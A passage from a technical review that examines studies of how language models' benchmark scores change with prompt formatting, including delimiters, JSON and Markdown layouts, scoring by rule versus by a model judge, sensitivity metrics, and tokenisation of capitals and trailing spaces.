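The two Llama models did not clearly differ on MMLU, where the larger one had a slightly smaller spread but a slightly higher standard deviation (4.1 points against 3.7). On CommonsenseQA, the larger model's spread was 11 points wider. However, the smaller model averaged only 29.9 per cent there, against 52.2 for the larger, and guessing would score 20, so with most delimiters the smaller model's score could not fall much further. The wider spread therefore shows that greater size did not make the model less sensitive to the delimiter, but it is weak evidence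 that size made it more sensitive.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports a more consistent benefit from model size, based on 50 open models. It measures changes inside the model rather than changes in accuracy. For each combination of input words that contributes noticeably to the answer, it takes the difference between the contributions under two templates and divides it by their average magnitude. A contribution that falls from 0.5 to 0.3 scores 0.5, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum. Larger models in the same series had lower averages, as did instruction-tuned models compared with their base versions. But even the steadiest of the 50, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 1.27, so the internal changes were still large in the most stable model.

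An earlier study of commercial models also supported the idea that bigger models are steadier. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on the same content in four layouts: plain text, Markdown (which marks headings with hash signs), and YAML and JSON, two notations for structured data. These were the MMLU scores.

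| Model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 9.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 54.2 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 81.0 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4-32k | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 3.5 |

JSON was the best layout for both GPT-3.5 models and the worst for both GPT-4 models. He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and the models also differed in their training. The wording of the four prompts also differed slightly, since the Markdown, YAML and JSON versions add headings such as "Persona" that the plain text lacks.

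The largest drop in the study was on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, where GPT-4-32k solved 76 per cent with plain text and 22 per cent with JSON. With JSON it usually wrote out its reasoning and stopped before writing any code, so the drop is weak evidence about its programming ability. The study's best-known figure, a variation of up to 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 on a code translation task, is hard to reconcile with its tables, where the model's largest gap on code translation is 11.9 points, or 18 per cent of the lower score.

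Newer models seem less affected by such layouts. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) asked 11 models to write database queries from descriptions of the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed for language models. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3 to 75.4 per cent across the formats, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy varied by 1.8 to 5.4 points between formats for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by 9.8 to 20.1 points for the five open models. McMillan's summary gives a range of 1.6 to 5.4 points for the commercial models, but this omits Claude Haiku 4.5, which varied by 12.2.

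These spreads come from single runs with about 100 questions per model and format, judging by the total number of answers. At 85 per cent accuracy, chance would produce an average spread of about 7 points among four formats if each were tested on different questions. The formats shared the same questions, which lowers that figure, but the strongest models' spreads could still be mostly noise. Llama 4 Maverick's 20-point spread is harder to explain by chance.

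*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown with plain text on five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and counted how many instructions each model followed when given between 10 and 160. Neither format was reliably better. In the two largest differences, both about 5 points, Gemini Flash did better with Markdown at 80 instructions and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen did better with plain text at 160.

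The best recent commercial models vary less in most of these comparisons, as they did when Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with spaces and line breaks. It isn't clear that size is the reason, because developers also train these models longer and on more varied material, and none of the studies separates the effect of size from that of training.

### What the attention scores explain

Su and colleagues looked for the cause with a dictionary lookup task. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the model has to find one key and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the delimiter.

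They then compared a line break with a space. For each prompt, they measured the score of the key the model needed against the average score of the other keys. With line breaks, the relevant key scored 25 per cent higher, a difference far too consistent to be chance. They conclude that a good delimiter directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

The word "attention" is misleading because the scores come from feature ablation, which removes or replaces part of the input and measures how much the output changes. They measure how strongly a key influences the answer, not how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives it. A model that finds the right entry must depend on the relevant key, so almost any change that raised accuracy would probably raise this score too. The result therefore describes what happens when the model succeeds more than it explains why a line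 break helps. A stronger test would be to change the attention weights directly in the prompts with spaces and check whether accuracy recovers.

It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to MMLU. In the lookup task the answer is in the prompt, but the solved examples in MMLU mainly show what form the answer should take, so the model has no key to find.

A character's frequency in training data does not seem to predict its score consistently. Su and colleagues counted five characters in Tulu, an open collection of training conversations, and line breaks made up 67 per cent of the total. Although ">" was almost ten times as common as the semicolon, the semicolon scored higher on MMLU by 11 points for Gemma and 5 points for Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen, ">" scored 11 points higher. The study does not indicate that any of these models was trained on Tulu, so the counts are only a rough guide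 to their training data.

### Two attempted remedies

The first remedy was fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Tulu twice, once with the usual line break in the chat layout and once with varied delimiters in its place. They report that the varied delimiters did not help, which they suspect is because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

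Su and colleagues' tables don't settle whether training with varied delimiters makes a model less sensitive to them. Across the 30 delimiters, the model's MMLU scores ranged from 57.0 to 58.1 after normal training and from 54.3 to 56.5 after training with varied delimiters. On the other two benchmarks, the spreads were between 1.5 and 2.2 points after either kind of training. The normally trained model therefore had hardly any sensitivity to remove. The paper gives no scores from before this training, so we can't tell whether normal training removed the problem or the model never had it. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, training on more templates did raise both performance and robustness.

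The second remedy was to add a line telling the model which character the questions are "separated by". Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The published table of averages has the "yes" and "no" labels swapped in its MMLU row and attaches two of the gains to the wrong models, so the figures below follow the full results.

| Benchmark | Model | Average before | Average after | Gain | Spread before | Spread after |
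|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 2.9 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 14.2 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 | 70.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
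| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Su and colleagues describe this as a gain in robustness, but the spread narrowed in only five of the nine cases. A model can get better on average and still depend heavily on the delimiter. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, accuracy nearly doubled while the spread grew by 17 points.

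On CommonsenseQA, the added line also tells the model that multiple-choice questions with answers follow. The original prompt apparently had no such introduction, so some of the gain may have come from the introduction alone. Testing the same sentence without naming the delimiter would have shown how much. The MMLU prompt already had an introductory line, so its gains are better evidence that naming the delimiter helps.

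The large gains on CommonsenseQA suggest that the models could already answer many of the questions they had been getting wrong. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama's scores also suggest this, since it got at least 71.8 per cent on that benchmark with every delimiter, while the untuned 8-billion-parameter model never got above 51.4. Su and colleagues used a plain set-up that resembles ordinary use and did not try to get the best score from each model, so some of the lost points may come from answers that were not in the expected form.

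For people who can't add a line to the prompt, Su and colleagues recommend a line break or an exclamation mark, both of which did well across the smaller open models. The advice doesn't hold for GPT-4o, which averaged 69.3 per cent on MMLU over all 30 delimiters but scored 67.1 with line breaks and 61.0 with exclamation marks.

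## The same answers scored by rule and by judgement

Some of GPT-4o's lowest scores in Su and colleagues' delimiter tests may come from replies that the extraction rule could not parse. Hua and colleagues argue that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They think models usually give the same answer under every template, but the scoring method detects it only under some.

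The study covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Four were small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice. These were ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which cover school science, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. The other three required written answers. These were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

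Hua and colleagues used 12 templates for each benchmark and generated the models' answers with greedy decoding. They scored the results both by rule and with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rule was probability scoring for the multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap for NarrativeQA and answer extraction for MATH. SimpleQA has no standard rule, so they scored it only with the judge.

### How a correct answer loses marks

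NarrativeQA's rule puts both texts in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and counts shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". One of the model's two words appears in the reference, so precision is 0.5. One of the reference's two words appears in the response, so recall is also 0.5. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

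The answer is correct but gets half marks. If one template leads the model to write "50" and another "Fifty", its score on this question changes even though both answers mean the same thing.

Probability scoring fails in a different way, when a response doesn't begin with its answer. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a response that opens with "Sure!", works out a least common multiple and only then chooses option C. Just before writing such a response, a model gives much of its probability to "Sure". The scoring software ignores that word and compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. If A has 0.02 and C has 0.01, the software records A, although the model goes on to choose C.

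Wang and colleagues measured how often the two disagree on MMLU, for four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and early 2024. They prompted the models to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Most probable letter differs from written answer | Accuracy by letter probability | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
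| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma-7B scores barely better than guessing by one method and gets half the questions right by the other. *My Answer is C* (2024) also reports that first-token scoring misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write and is more sensitive to the prompt's format.

Five of Hua and colleagues' 12 multiple-choice templates can cause this problem because they ask for a reply that begins with words other than the options, such as "I have chosen option" or "The answer is". A model that follows these instructions won't start with one of the options, so the probabilities at the start of its reply may be a poor guide to which one it would choose.

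### What changed with a judge

The clearest case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

Several templates must have scored far below the best, because a single bad one can't explain the first figure. If one template had scored 25 per cent and the other eleven 90, the standard deviation would have been only about 18 points. Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent, but the model's written answers were right about 90 per cent of the time. Under the worst templates, the scoring apparently had almost no connection with what the model would have answered.

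The paper also reports that Gemma-2's accuracy, as scored by the judge, varied by 0.17 between templates. That can't be right, because 12 scores with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones:

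ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one template ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Swapping the two neighbours lowers ρ by 0.2, whether their scores are a tenth of a point apart or ten points. Hua and colleagues averaged ρ over all pairs of templates.

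| Benchmark | Scored by rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the first three rows, "same models" means the four open ones. For NarrativeQA it means Llama-3.1 and the three commercial models, because the stories were too long for the others. (The paper's text gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA by rule, but its table gives 0.59.)

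The average on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92, the value that would result if 60 per cent of template pairs ranked the four models identically and the rest swapped two neighbouring models. On GPQA Diamond, however, the ranking of the open models was still unstable with the judge, at 0.50. That may be partly chance, since the benchmark has only 198 questions.

The correlations for all seven models overstate how consistently the models rank, because the two groups' scores are far apart. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models averaged 94 to 96 per cent when scored by the judge, and the open ones 83 to 90. If the three commercial models always ranked above the four open ones, the average correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each group were random.

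MATH scores were already stable under rule-based scoring. The scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent, so a fraction and the matching decimal can both count as correct. A careful rule can therefore work as well as a judge, which supports Hua and colleagues' view that crude scoring is at fault. The MATH prompts also contained solved examples, which show the model what form its answer should take.

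Two older models' scores also varied less across templates when a judge did the scoring. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral-7B, so the steadiness is not just a result of newer models being better. Mistral-7B, whose scores varied less than Llama-2-7B's under rule-based scoring, is also the model whose letter probabilities best matched its written answers in Wang and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different versions of it.

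These results are good evidence that probability scoring can exaggerate sensitivity in instruction-tuned models, but less direct evidence that rules misread correct answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rule and the judge scored different things, because probability scoring does not use the written reply. Both methods scored the same text only on NarrativeQA and MATH, and on MATH the method made almost no difference.

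### What the templates left out

Hua and colleagues tested a different kind of change from those in FormatSpread and the delimiter study. Each of their multiple-choice templates words the instruction differently, and most also change how the options are introduced and labelled, with letters in eight templates and numbers in four. No template changes only the letter case or a single space, and they contain no solved examples, so there is no delimiter between examples to vary. The MATH templates are closer to those studies because they mostly change short labels and line breaks around the problem, but the solved examples change too.

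This matters because paraphrases may be the milder kind of change. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the worst paraphrase lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less on average, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. The worst padding lowered the six open models' scores by between 5.4 and 21.6 points. They suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may even make a question easier by putting it in more standard language. Both Romanou and colleagues and Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases.

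This comparison doesn't refute Hua and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues asked the models for the letter of the answer, so some of the losses from padding could also come from replies in an unexpected form. Settling the question would require a judge to score the answers models give under FormatSpread's formats. The original study found large spreads under two scoring rules, but neither rule took the meaning of the answer into account.

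Small changes to a prompt also affect written answers. Wang and colleagues introduced typing errors into each question four times and measured the entropy of the resulting answers, which is zero when all four agree and 0.81 when one differs. For Gemma-7B, average entropy was 0.60 by letter probability and a third lower, 0.40, by written answer. An average of 0.40 would result if one of the four answers differed on about half the questions and all four agreed on the rest. For Mistral-7B, using the written answer did not reduce entropy (0.32 by letter probability, 0.34 by written answer).

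### Whether the judge is steady

Replacing a rule with a model judge could just move the sensitivity from the tested model to the judge. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received the same item under two differently worded instructions, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge also received an identical prompt twice. The difference between a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts and on reworded ones separates the effect of the wording from run-to-run variation.

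A Claude Haiku model, for instance, always gave the same verdict on a statement when it saw the same prompt twice, but only 95.6 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. When it rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording lowered its agreement from 99.8 to 79.2 per cent. Across judges, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points on factual accuracy and 18.1 on coherence. Agreement also fell by 3.4 and 4.5 points on two tasks that required choosing between texts, but these drops did not meet the study's threshold for a meaningful effect once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that rewording a judging prompt changed the majority verdict on several questions, though it tested only ten.

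Hua and colleagues' result largely holds despite this, because their judge had an easier task. It was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it, using the same instruction for every template. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of three students who marked a sample of the responses. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results, except that the standard deviation of Gemini's own accuracy fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. There is less reason to trust a judge that has to rate quality or has no reference answer.

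### Stable averages and changing answers

The students' marks also show that a model's average score can stay steady across templates while its answers to some questions switch between correct and incorrect. The students marked 3,600 responses, covering 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. On 73 per cent of the questions, the 12 responses were all correct or all incorrect. The figure was 88 per cent on SimpleQA, 86 on ARC-Challenge, 80 on OpenbookQA, 68 on MATH, 66 on NarrativeQA and 52 on GPQA Diamond.

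Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but at least one template changed the result on more than a quarter of the questions. Even on MATH, which had the most stable ranking of any benchmark, results changed on about a third of the sampled questions.

Ten questions and two formats are enough to see how this happens.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
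|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 80% |
| Format B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |

The spread is zero, but four of the ten results depend on the format.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed PSS, the average difference over pairs of prompts, to catch such changes. For one question and n prompts, the formula is:

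S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (n(n − 1)/2)

Y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and PSS is the average of S over the questions. The table has only one pair, so S is 1 for questions 7 to 10 and 0 for the others, and PSS is 0.4.

PSS is also a fairer way to read the students' marks. The share of questions with 12 matching results can only fall as testers add templates, whereas PSS estimates how often a switch from one template to another changes the result. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If a is the model's accuracy, two templates give different results on this share of questions:

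2a(1 − a)(1 − κ)

On ARC-Challenge, κ was 0.77 and Gemma-2's accuracy was about 90 per cent, which gives 4 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, κ was 0.67, which gives 14 to 16 per cent for any accuracy between 30 and 70 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues regard a PSS below 0.1, or 10 per cent, as robust, so by their standard Gemma-2 was robust on ARC-Challenge's school science questions but not on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level ones.

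A strong model can still be sensitive by this measure. On the HumanEval programming problems, Zhuo and colleagues measured a PSS of 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3-70B had a lower average score than either, but its PSS was only 0.07. On problems that were hard for Llama, it tended to fail under every prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some. A low PSS therefore doesn't show that a model is capable, since a model that is always wrong has a PSS of zero.

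Zhuo and colleagues also found sensitivity to wording when a model judged the responses. They had GPT-4 models rewrite the requests in Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, and a judge rated the responses from 0 to 1. The average difference between versions of the same request was about 0.25 to 0.27 for each of five models. For comparison, the average difference between the responses of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B was 0.275. Some of the difference between versions must come from inconsistency in the judge, but we can't know how much without repeated ratings of the same response.

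Romanou and colleagues use the same right-or-wrong results to divide up the variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The total variance in the ten-question table is 0.16. Differences between questions account for 0.06 and changes of format within a question for 0.10, or 62.5 per cent. In the paper's own data, changes to the prompts accounted for about half the variance in most open models and over a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

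These shares can be large even when the format changes few results. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in each of two formats but misses a different question in each. The format then accounts for about half of the variance, although only two of the 100 results changed.

### When the wrong answers differ

Spread and PSS are based on whether answers are correct, so they don't detect changes from one wrong answer to another. If the correct answer is C, both are zero for a model that answers B to every version of the question and for one that answers A, then B, then D.

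Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that ignores the correct answer altogether. It measures how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the one that produced it:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log(P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ))|

Here xⱼ is one of N prompts, yⱼ is the model's response to it, and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions.

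Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.8 on the first of two prompts and 0.4 on the second, and gives "D" 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so its answer changes from "B" to "D". The two terms are |log(0.4/0.8)| = 0.69 and |log(0.1/0.5)| = 1.61, and ψ is their average, 1.15. Now suppose it answers "B" to both, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Both terms are 0.41, so ψ is 0.41. The index therefore reflects a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same.

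Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using spelling errors, paraphrases and 20 templates based on FormatSpread's grammar. On MMLU, every model was more sensitive to templates than to paraphrases. The chat version of Llama-3-8B had logarithmic sensitivity scores of 1.05 for templates and 0.13 for paraphrases. This means that changing the template typically raised or lowered the probability of a response by a factor of 2.9 per token, and paraphrasing by a factor of 1.1. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the larger effect in seven of the eight models. A model's sensitivity to paraphrasing is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity to formatting on multiple-choice questions.

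But POSIX doesn't show that the templates changed what the models would have chosen. If a template leads a model to write "Answer: C" instead of "C", the probabilities of both strings change and the index rises. The index therefore responds to how an answer is written as well as to its content, which is close to the problem that Hua and colleagues describe. POSIX also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models, and 21 prompts require 420 comparisons for each question.

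### When software cannot read the answer

*Format Sensitivity Index*, a July 2026 preprint by Deep Mehta of Adobe, measures unreadable answers, which have so far counted as a fault in the test. Mehta put the same questions into five wrappers, templates that ask for the answer in different forms. The forms were the answer alone, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, and some reasoning followed by the answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per wrapper, giving 140,000 responses.

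Besides the index (FSI), Mehta calculated PSI, the spread in the share of responses from which the software could extract an answer. The figures are averages over the seven tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Spread in accuracy (FSI) | Spread in readable answers (PSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

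Phi-4's spread in accuracy is over 30 times Qwen's, though the ratio is imprecise because Qwen's spread is small enough to be mostly noise. With the JSON wrapper, 85.3 per cent of Phi-4's responses began with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a code block in Markdown. The software could read only 2.8 per cent of its responses and marked 0.7 per cent correct.

Across the 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and readability had a correlation of 0.825. After allowing for average differences between models, tasks and wrappers, readability explained 82 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy. Part of this link is automatic because unreadable answers count as wrong. A model with 3 per cent readable answers cannot score above 3 per cent. Still, the result shows that the large spreads came mainly from unreadable answers, as Hua and colleagues would predict.

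Those answers are measurement errors if the test is meant to measure knowledge of science. A person would accept the right letter inside a code fence, and a programmer could remove the fence with a line of code. The test itself may also have caused some failures. Mehta limited responses to 24 tokens, which leaves little room when the wrapper asks for reasoning first, and a response that stops before its last line contains no answer to extract.

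One reason to call them real failures is that companies often use programs to read a model's answers. Suppose a program sends a customer's message to a model and needs back a JSON object with the name of a department. If the object arrives inside a code fence and the program can't read it, the message won't reach a department, even if the model chose a sensible one. Mehta's prompt also included the instruction "No markdown", which Phi-4 didn't follow. A judge that overlooked the fence would give the model full marks even when the program couldn't read its answer.

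Each argument is right for a different use, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. Mehta recommends publishing the share of readable answers alongside accuracy. Accuracy calculated on the readable answers alone can mislead, because those answers may not be typical. For Phi-4 with the JSON wrapper, it would be 25 per cent (0.7 divided by 2.8), which is a poor measure of the model's ability to answer the questions. Software that forces a model to produce valid JSON should remove most parsing failures, but Mehta did not test whether the answers would then stay the same across wrappers.

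The wrappers are a looser test of format sensitivity than FormatSpread's formats, because some request JSON and others a bare answer, and a model should respond differently to each. Phi-4 failed to produce the form requested. Removing the space after a colon doesn't request a different form, so if that change made a readable answer unreadable, it would be format sensitivity in the strict sense. A program waiting for the answer would fail in either case.

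## Trailing spaces and capital letters as different tokens

A capital letter or an extra space can change a prompt's tokens, which explains some kinds of format sensitivity but not others.

### How a word becomes tokens

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. The developers start with a large collection of text split into single characters. They find the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, join them into a new piece, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. To split a new text, the tokeniser starts from single characters and applies the joins in the same order.

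```
Joins, in order:  i+n   in+g   r+u   ru+n   n+ing   run+ning

r u n n i n g
r u n n in g
r u n n ing
ru n n ing
run n ing
run ning
running
```

None of these joins applies to "RUNNING", because the software treats "R" and "r" as unrelated characters. A real tokeniser also has joins for capitals, but fewer, because capitals are rarer in the text it is built from. Pairs such as "uN" hardly ever occur, so "RuNnInG" stays split into small pieces. Dillitzer and colleagues compared the results across several model families.

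| Tokeniser | running | RUNNING | RuNnInG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | running | RUNNING | Ru / N / n / In / G |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 | running | RUN / NING | Ru / N / n / In / G |
| Mistral | running | R / UN / NING | Ru / N / n / In / G |

Longer words break up more. "UNBELIEVABLY" becomes five tokens in Gemma 2, six in Llama 3 and seven in Mistral.

Changing a word's case changes its token, even when the word isn't split into pieces. "Running" and "running" are separate entries in the vocabulary, each with its own list of learned numbers, and nothing in the tokeniser records that they are the same word. The model has to learn this from the contexts in which the two appear. Its training text contains many examples of common words in ordinary capitals, but very few of forms like "RuNnInG".

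### Capitals everywhere, or only on the answer

Dillitzer and colleagues tested whether letter case also changes a model's answers. They changed the capitalization of prompts in 15 ways for nine text models and four models that also process images. The text benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), ARC-Challenge and SQuADv2, which tests reading comprehension. Some schemes changed the whole prompt, while others used the answer key to single out the correct answer.

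These are the MMLU-Pro scores, in per cent, of the seven text models that answer without writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Usual case | All lower case | All capitals | Correct answer in capitals, rest lower case | Correct answer in alternating case, rest lower case | Correct answer in lower case, rest alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
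| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 29.4 | 28.1 | 44.4 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.9 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 39.3 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 32.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 61.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

Recasing the whole prompt changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, except on ARC-Challenge, where the largest change was a 6-point fall for Gemma-3-1B when the prompt was in capitals. Judging by the steps between scores, that test had only 117 questions, so the fall amounts to seven fewer correct answers.

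Putting the correct answer in capitals raised every model's score, by up to 15 points. Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that models have learned to treat capitals as a sign of importance, which is plausible. But these gains don't show that capitals improve a model's reasoning, because the capitals marked which answer was correct.

Alternating case on the correct answer lowered the scores of five of the seven models. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.6 to 41.9 per cent. Dillitzer and colleagues argue that the odd spelling draws too much attention and disrupts the meaning. Another possibility is that the model can read the option but avoids it because it looks wrong. The last column gives this some support, because scores moved by less than 4 points when the question and the wrong options were in alternating case. If the model couldn't read the fragments, it should have had trouble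 with the question too. This evidence is not conclusive, because the correct answer was then the only option in ordinary lower case, and the model could have chosen it without reading the question. A prompt entirely in alternating case would have been a better test, but it was not among the 15 schemes.

The token counts also make it unclear how much of each prompt changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, putting the prompts in all capitals made them only 7.7 per cent longer in tokens, and alternating the case of everything except the answer made them 21.4 per cent longer. Both figures should be much higher if most words split the way "running" does. Perhaps part of each prompt, such as the instructions, kept its usual case. If so, the small effects reported for recasing a whole prompt may be underestimates.

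Dillitzer and colleagues say that the shift in attention towards recased words is not a by-product of splitting them into more tokens. One of their arguments is that putting the answer in alternating case drew about as much extra attention to it when the rest of the prompt was in capitals as when it was in lower case, although the capitals added more tokens. But those tokens were outside the answer, which was split the same way both times, so the comparison can't rule out splitting as the cause. Splitting could matter because one passage in the paper defines the measure as the sum of the attention on all the answer's tokens, and a word split into five tokens can receive more in total than a word kept as one. Gemma 2 is better evidence, since it showed the same shift even though it keeps some capitalised words whole.

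In a simpler experiment that avoids the problem of counting tokens, Dillitzer and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 short sentences and asked which word had received its "primary focus". The model named a preselected word 12.6 per cent of the time in ordinary text, 93.0 per cent when only that word was in capitals and 10.8 per cent when the whole sentence was. The model's answers may not describe its internal workings, but the result shows that a word in capitals stands out only when the words around it are not in capitals.

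The claim that reasoning models are less sensitive to case is weaker than it looks. With ordinary text, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7 per cent, both well below chance. The set-up was probably faulty, perhaps because a limit stopped the models before they reached an answer, and scores that low have almost no room to fall. The researchers also measured attention before the models had written anything, so reasoning can't have reduced the effect of case on attention. That effect wasn't clearly smaller in proportion for the reasoning model either. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised the attention on the answer from 0.006 to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen2.5-7B, a rise of about 70 per cent in both.

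### A space at the end of the prompt

A prompt that ends in a space causes problems because many tokens include the space before a word. The brackets below mark the tokens in a typical split.

```
Training text:          [Plants][ take][ in][ carbon][ dioxide]

Prompt without a space: [Plants][ take][ in][ carbon]
Needed next:            [ dioxide]

Prompt with a space:    [Plants][ take][ in][ carbon][ ]
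Needed next:            [dioxide]
```

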